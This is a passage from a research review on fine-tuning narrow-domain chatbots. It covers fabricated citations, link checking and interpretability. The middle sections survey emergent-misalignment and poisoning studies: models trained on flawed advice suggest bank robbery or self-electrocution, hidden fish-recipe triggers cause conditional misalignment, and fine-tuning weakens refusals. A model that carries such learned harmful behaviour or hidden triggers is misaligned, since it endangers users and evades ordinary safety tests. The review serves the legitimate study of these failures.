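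The highest rate came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It averaged 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its links, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has opened, but they couldn't confirm this.

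They describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete, and some links counted as invented probably led to real pages that nobody had saved. These systems are also several generations old.

#### What checking each link repairs

In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens and looks it up in the archive. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing each answer.

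| Model | Dead links before (%) | Dead links after (%) | Links the tool couldn't classify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

The improvement is large, but the rates after checking are probably underestimates. Paywalls and sites that block automated visits left many links unclassified. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to all three models, the true rates are about 1% to 3%.

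The model also has to act on the warnings. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

The tool tests only whether a page exists. Like limiting citations to known titles, it would probably have caught Llama's invented CDC page, but not a real page that doesn't support the advice.

### What still needs judgement

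Some of these restrictions make an error impossible, while checking links only makes it less common.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citing only documents in a publisher's database | Citations to documents that don't exist | Whether the document is relevant, what it decides and whether it still applies |
| Forced quotation | Changed words inside a quotation | Whether the quotation leaves out a condition, and whether the text around it is right |
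| Citing only pages the system has opened | Invented addresses | Whether the page supports the claim |
| Checking links afterwards | Nothing completely, though few dead links remain | Whether the page supports the claim |

A developer can combine a closed legal database with forced quotation, for example by requiring the model to quote full sentences from the database and link to each source. A reader could then be sure that the document and the quoted words were real, but would still have to decide whether they answered the question.

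Models can help with that decision, but they often choose a source even when none of the available ones fits. Demir gave models passages from court opinions with the holding of a cited case removed, and asked them to pick the correct holding from five. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six general models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly small, inexpensive models with little or no time to reason, so the strongest models might do better.

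Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the same items, but it rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one, compared with less than 8% for the general models. Accepting the best general model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations and left the disagreements for a person to review.

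## Narrow training data and behaviour outside the domain

In experiments since 2025, models trained on bad advice about one subject have given harmful answers about many others, while keeping most of their earlier knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on nutrition can therefore change its answers on unrelated subjects without removing its ability to discuss them.

### Bad advice on one subject

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some cases told users to electrocute themselves (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). This was the first observed case of what researchers call emergent misalignment.

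Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. Copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, which the team defined as showing intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. One copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

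Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and someone skimming a corpus is likely to miss them. About 23% of the test prompts concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the health models' domain, but that can't explain the results for cars or law.

The effect also occurs in small models. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, as Wang and colleagues report. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on 168 prompts from outside its training domain.

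*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of flawed and sound data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 5,400 examples at a time, then asked it general questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent. The rate before fine-tuning was 0.08%.

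| Subject of the training data | After sound answers | After flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.00 | 19.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 25.29 |
| Security | 0.12 | 26.25 |
| Programming | 1.34 | 4.01 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the gap between training on sound medical answers and training on flawed ones is far too large to be chance. Training on one subject doesn't cause the harm by itself.

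### How much depends on the model and the test

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

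A model that goes from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.306 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 0.217. Models trained on sound answers to the same questions scored near zero.

Other factors may partly explain both extreme results. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA additions reached the attention layers in only a quarter of its network, which may explain why so little changed.

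Most studies use the same eight general questions, which can miss real changes in behaviour. Models trained on insecure code or flawed mathematics averaged 0.00 on these questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 in the models trained on code and deception rose by 0.31 in those trained on mathematics.

### Which questions go wrong

Harmful behaviour learned from narrow training data spreads unevenly to other questions, and researchers can partly predict where it will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with the average for the training data. The closer the question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and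 colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning could be used to predict which answers would be misaligned afterwards.

The format of the training data matters as well as its subject. When Li's team rewrote the training examples in another format, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. When they instead prompted models to act out an evil character, the harm in the answers showed no relation to distance from the training data. They take this difference between prompted and fine-tuned models as evidence against the explanation that Wang's team favours, that training on wrong answers strengthens a malicious character the model learned in pretraining. Both accounts may be right, since a character strengthened by training could appear more readily in settings that resemble the training data.

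Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice and measured how far it spread to subjects such as cooking and DIY. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate within it)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly unsafe answers spread as the model learns them. Common ways of limiting fine-tuning, including low-rank LoRA, barely changed the slope and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

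Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope from medicine to DIY (0.37) than training only the first three (0.63). If α is −1 in both cases and the model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, it would give unsafe answers to about 26% of DIY questions with the lower slope and 36% with the higher one. If the medical rate were 50%, the slope would not affect the DIY rate.

Flattery spread further. Models trained to flatter users who asked for legal advice flattered them about as much on other subjects, whichever layers the team trained. A warm coaching style like the one Haveri and Liga taught their health model would probably spread the same way, but would usually do less harm.

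### A few bad documents in a good corpus

Real training datasets rarely contain only incorrect answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly incorrect, but for programming it appeared only when insecure code made up 75% of the answers.

A smaller share of harmful examples can still cause misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But when the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

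A dietary corpus could have a similar fault if all its bad advice concerned one topic, such as supplements. The poisonous recipes were deliberately malicious, so honest mistakes might have a weaker effect. Still, a developer should test the model with questions that mention each topic in the corpus, including questions that are mainly about something else.

#### Remedies

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to stop the spread during training. The table shows results for the flawed medical data.

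| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| Adding an "evil" signal inside the model during training only | 0.17 | 29.67 |
| Mixing in 5% general examples, chosen at random | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| Mixing in 5% general examples, chosen for the purpose | 1.48 | 52.35 |

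The "evil" signal works because the model no longer has to change its weights in that direction to fit the bad answers. The chosen examples were those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. The team prefers selecting examples this way because it interferes least with learning, whereas the drift penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols.

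Correcting the corpus matters more than any of these methods, none of which makes the medical advice safe. With the chosen examples, the model does better on a general safety test but still gives misaligned answers to half of medical questions.

Training on good data afterwards can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and removed nearly all its measured misalignment with 35 training steps on secure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a similarly quick improvement in a model trained on bad financial advice largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 helpful examples, some misalignment remained and appeared when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

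### Old bird names and old guidelines

Even harmless training data can have odd effects. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century.

Ye's team built software to search for more such cases and found 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that changed a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, including the nineteenth-century manner. Many looked like ordinary training data. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample identified an effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team found the datasets using a very small model, but 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. For the nineteenth-century manner, the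 figure was 85%.

These numbers don't measure how often ordinary datasets have side effects, because the software was searching for datasets that do. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. But such side effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which came to light only after release.

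A model fine-tuned on old dietary guidelines might learn to give outdated answers in general. For example, a model trained on sodium advice from 2010 might also give 2010's advice on eggs, even if the corpus never mentions eggs. There appears to be no published test of this.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model on old text would change it only shallowly. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), researchers used a model's verb tenses to infer which year it treated as current. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved it only to nearby years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise distinguishes models trained from scratch on old text from modern models fine-tuned on it, because only the former have a real knowledge cutoff. A model fine-tuned on old guidelines could therefore sound dated but still retain information from the new ones.

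But it might not use them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that give outdated facts even though they can produce the newer ones. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. Old medical literature already leads to errors without fine-tuning. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites a test in which eight models often gave outdated medical verdicts because older papers dominated their training data.

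Dates help less when the old advice is in a retrieved document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave models the same historical evidence with two different current dates, one before and one after newer evidence replaced it. The date alone rarely changed how the models used the evidence. If the document stated when it stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A developer who has to keep the American Heart Association's 2021 statement should therefore mark it as replaced on March 31, 2026, rather than rely on the year in its title.

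Outdated advice may also be wrong by today's standards, so training on it might cause emergent misalignment. The flawed answers in these experiments came from models told to write bad advice, whereas old guidelines were written in good faith and were mostly sensible. So the effect is probably much weaker, if it exists at all, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What sound data can still change

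Fine-tuning on a sound corpus doesn't seem to make a model malicious, but it can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless material, including medical exam questions. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a general instruction set, 34.5% to 39.5% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded.

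*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests after fine-tuning, even when they trust the corpus.

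### Removing a subject from the model

Fine-tuning doesn't confine a model to its new corpus. The *Cite Pretrain* model trained only on fictional documents still answered about half of a set of trivia questions. To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer has to remove that subject from the data before pretraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons, such as techniques for modifying viruses. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those it judged harmless.

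The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the dangerous topics when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions about these topics, where a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the subject. The team had already removed the easiest questions to guess, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

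The gap also persisted after further training. The team tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to quickly disable one of them, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

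But the filtered models still answered questions about a relevant paper well when the prompt included its abstract. This is a weakness for preventing misuse, but it is close to ideal for a system meant to answer only from approved documents, because the model can use a document about a subject without having knowledge from training to rely on instead.

That would be hard to achieve for diet. A developer would have to pretrain a new model without most writing about food and health, a much larger and vaguer subject than weapons-related biology. The model might then understand the guidelines less well. A narrower filter for, say, drug doses might be more practical, but O'Brien's team didn't test one.

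### Declining questions outside the corpus

A model may still answer questions about a subject missing from its training data. *TimeCapsule* (2026) asked a model limited to nineteenth-century text about airplanes, computers and the internet. The model interpreted the words by analogy rather than declining to answer, and linked "computer" to calculation and statistics.

There is little evidence on how ordinary domain fine-tuning affects abstention. A direct test would compare a model's responses to questions outside its permitted subject before and after fine-tuning, but there seem to be no published results of this kind for diet or medicine. Most related studies instead train models to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions. On world knowledge, refusals of unanswerable questions rose sharply,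 but accuracy fell slightly and the model refused somewhat more questions it should have answered.

Fine-tuning on a corpus in which every question gets an answer could well make a model less likely to decline questions outside its domain, since no example shows it declining. Adding refusals to the training data would help, as would a separate check for responses outside the domain. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) pairs a general 8-billion-parameter model with a much smaller one trained on medical questions and answers to help identify responses outside medicine.

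The tools for a direct test already exist. *OffTopicEval* (2025) sorts questions by whether they fall within a system's subject, a related subject or an unrelated one. For a sodium chatbot, these might be questions about salt in bread, the dose of a blood pressure drug and car insurance. *AbstentionBench* (2025) provides a rule for marking the replies, under which a direct answer without enough caveats doesn't count as abstention. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, which provides a way to compare the two versions.

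The related questions are the most important because a user who has just received good advice on salt may trust the same chatbot about a drug dose, and the original model may have learned enough about the drug to give a plausible answer. The developer should give both versions the same system prompt, so that refusals caused by an instruction don't look like an effect of the training.

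## Whether narrow training makes a model easier to interpret

The claim that narrow training makes a model easier to interpret can mean that people know what the model trained on, can trace an answer to training text, or can explain the computation behind the answer. Suppose a chatbot fine-tuned on nutrition pages gives 2,300 milligrams as the sodium limit. A list of the pages shows what it trained on, but not which page the number came from, if any, or how the model got from the question to the number.

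### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from the model

Narrow fine-tuning often leaves evidence of its subject inside the network, so someone who receives only the finished model may be able to learn what it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found this evidence by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text.

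The team ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model and recorded the middle layer's activations (h) at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the average mostly reflects whatever fine-tuning adds to the model's processing of any text. To interpret the average, the team inserted it into a prompt of repeated words and looked at which tokens the model then gave high probability. They also added it to the activations while the model generated text, a technique called steering.

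One model was trained on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false baking tips, such as heating the oven to 450°F. The most likely token was "Culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and the others had trained on bad advice, a word-guessing game or number sequences that made the model prefer cats. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had trained on, and another language model graded its description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, while a 4 or 5 required more specific findings.

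| What the agent had | Models graded 2 or higher (%) | Models graded 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts of its own | 39 | 1 |
| Activation differences and no prompts of its own | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts of its own | 91 | 30 |

This is strong evidence that an outsider can recover the subject of narrow training. The average difference doesn't help much to explain a single answer, because it is the same whatever the user asks. For a nutrition chatbot, it might show that the training concerned food, but not why the chatbot gave one sodium limit rather than another. It would be most useful to a hospital that bought a model without its training data, though the hospital would also need the original model for comparison.

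#### Why ordinary text weakens the trace

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict them better by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference between the two models' activations and replacing it with the original model's component. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the bias towards cake had been hurting their predictions there.

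A constant bias towards cake no longer helps the model in training when some of the training text is about other things. The team added web text to the 40,000 documents. One web text for every ten documents already weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, although this drop was much larger for a small Llama model than for the other two.

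A faint trace doesn't mean fine-tuning had little effect. Mixing general conversations into the bad advice weakened the trace, but the models were still misaligned.

More realistic fine-tuning leaves a weaker trace. The trace was almost absent in models that other researchers had adapted to images of food, medicine or the Earth's surface, probably because the training examples were more varied. Comparing general models before and after chat training also showed no clear trace. The Japanese nutrition chatbot might have a trace of intermediate strength, since its examples share a subject and a format, but there are only 2,233 of them, and smaller training sets left weaker traces. Its use of LoRA probably wouldn't weaken the trace much, because LoRA left nearly as clear a trace as training all the weights.

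Narrow training can therefore make a model easier to interpret in this sense, but partly because the model has overfitted. Mixing general text into the training data to avoid overfitting also makes the trace harder to read.

### Matching an answer to training text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches this data for parts of a model's answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that means searching 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

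1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and unusual.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
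4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole answer.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the software looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this list and checks the entries on either side. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

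If OLMo writes "less than 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day" and more than ten documents contain those words, the system shows ten of them at random, so it may leave out the page that most affected the model. The model could also have learned the limit from pages that word it differently. And one of the ten might contain the sentence "It is a myth that everyone needs less than 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day", which rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

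Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name split the matching text into shorter pieces that appeared in many documents.

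#### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions come closer to measuring cause. They estimate how a model's weights, and therefore its answers, would change if developers added a passage to the training data or removed one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In simplified form, the influence of document j on answer i is gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ, where gⱼ describes how training on the document would change the weights, gᵢ describes how the answer's probability responds to changes in the weights, and H adjusts for how sharply the model's overall loss curves in each direction. The estimate holds only for small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse's team acknowledged that it can poorly match the result of retraining.

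The documents that most influence an answer are often not the ones that most resemble it. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 training documents by influence and by word matching, the method OLMoTrace uses for its final ranking. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the two top-100 lists shared an average of 11 documents, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

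*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found a similar split in a model with 8 billion parameters. Word matching was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while an influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. The difference shrank as models grew and trained on more text. A passage may therefore support an answer but have little influence on it, or the reverse.

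A small corpus makes this kind of tracing much more practical. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics cards to estimate influence for one prompt, so they used only 100,000 documents. The Brazilian health model was trained further on text from just 178 guidelines. With so few, a developer could feasibly retrain the model without one guideline and its paraphrases.

An answer might stay the same because another guideline contains the same fact, or because the model learned it in pretraining. Narrowing the fine-tuning corpus doesn't reveal what was in the pretraining data, which is often secret. Internal citations don't establish where an answer came from either, as the Copenhagen example showed.

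### The components behind a citation

Explaining the computation means finding which parts of the network produce an output and how. In June 2026, van Dort and Heuss tried to explain how Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, produces citations. They gave it short factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the irrelevant one was a sentence of the same form about something else. After answering, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

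The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into the other and measures the effect:

score = (D after patching − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

D is the model's preference for the citation bracket over the full stop. Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and that replacing one component's activity in the irrelevant run with its activity from the relevant run raises D to 1. The replacement restores 3 of the 6 points between the two runs, so the component's score is 0.5.

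Many components were involved. In the first layer, a feed-forward block strengthened the signal for "Uganda" in the document. The signal for "Uganda" in the question then carried information about whether the document had also mentioned Uganda, and components in the middle layers passed this information on. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

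The model's internal state at the answer ("Kampala") mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, especially whether the document and the question mention the same thing.

That conclusion needs some caution, because in this test the model only had to match the country's name to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A document such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would be a harder test, since it mentions the right country without answering the question. The researchers also didn't map how the model produced its answers, so they don't know how far answering and citing share components.

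They were able to correct some citation failures by strengthening or weakening the components they had found:

| Failure | Change to the components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citation, one document | Output multiplied by 1.2 | More than 90% corrected |
| Unwarranted citation, one document | Output multiplied by 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
| Wrong set of citations, several documents | Output multiplied by 1.2 | Fully correct sets rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |

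The first two results suggest that the components affect citation, though 13 cases is a small number. The third is a large relative gain, but almost all the answers still had the wrong set of citations. Strengthening the components also slightly increased unwarranted citations when the document was irrelevant.

These changes affect whether a citation appears but not whether the model used the document, so they could also add citations to facts the model recalled from memory. The study also didn't test a specialised model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on a narrow corpus would make the process simpler.

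### Narrowing the tool instead of the model

Researchers can also specialise the tool they use to look inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the activation and b is a fixed starting point. Each d is a direction that ideally represents one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training penalises using many features at once, so most of the f values are zero.

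O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that autoencoders trained on general text use too many of their features on common patterns. They cite earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an autoencoder's 34 million features covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

They trained their own autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models as the models processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They then compared these with GemmaScope, a set of general autoencoders for the same models. The medical ones explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations, which is calculated as

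1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur. Some of the GemmaScope features active on medical text merely tracked words such as "often" or "a" and "an".

The narrow training applied only to the autoencoder, so Gemma's weights and answers stayed the same. An autoencoder trained on medical questions should also have some advantage on medical text. As O'Neill and colleagues note, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so any one list of features is only one possible description of the model. Still, a developer who wants to study how a model handles dietary questions could keep a general model and train an autoencoder on dietary text.

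### Comparing a narrow model with a general one

No published study seems to properly test whether narrow training makes a model's computation easier to explain. The closest is *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, which applied the same analysis to UltraMedical and the general Llama 3.1 8B. It split the score for each possible answer into direct contributions from the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and measured how accurate each component would be on its own.

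Medical training changed very little about which components were most accurate. When the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term, the same four components ranked highest in both, and the full rankings agreed well (weighted τ = 0.72, where 1 means identical order). Removing the top 20 components reduced both models' accuracy to chance. The rankings agreed somewhat less (0.59) when the models had to judge whether a word was jargon.

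The models differed mainly in how much weight their components had. UltraMedical relied more on components that pushed towards the label "jargon", and it mislabelled ordinary words such as "tablet". Of the 368 words that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were ordinary words labelled as jargon. Adjusting the components' weights raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to the general model's 58.8%.

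By this measure, the specialised model was no easier to explain than the general one. But the study covers only one pair of models and leaves out indirect effects between components. UltraMedical's training data and procedure may also have had effects unrelated to medicine. The researchers tried to train their own controlled version, but the results weren't reliable enough to use.

*TinyStories* (2023) is more encouraging but less conclusive. It found recognisable roles for some attention heads and neurons in small models trained on simple stories. For example, some heads attended to words a fixed distance back, while others attended to the characters' names. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and attributes the clarity to the models' small size. The model used to study attention had only one layer, and a model of that size trained on general text might be just as easy to interpret.

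A fair test would need several things:

- Two copies of the same model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on text in the same format. One would train only on dietary text and the other on varied text that includes some of it. The researchers should repeat this with several random seeds.
- Questions that both models answer correctly, so that a difference in knowledge doesn't look like a difference in clarity.
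- The same tools for both. If the researchers use sparse autoencoders, they should train one for each model on identical text, or they may end up measuring the effect of a narrower instrument.
- A measure of interpretability chosen in advance.

A simple measure would be the number of layers needed to retrieve a fact, which Hochman and colleagues measured in general models. A more convincing test would be for researchers to explain how each model reached an answer, then predict how the answer would change if they disabled a component or altered the question. If their predictions were right more often for the dietary model, it would be easier to interpret in a useful sense.

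Fine-tuning might change a model too little to show a difference, as apparently happened with UltraMedical. The claim would be more likely to hold up in a comparison of two small models trained from scratch, one on writing about food and health and the other on a general collection of the same size.
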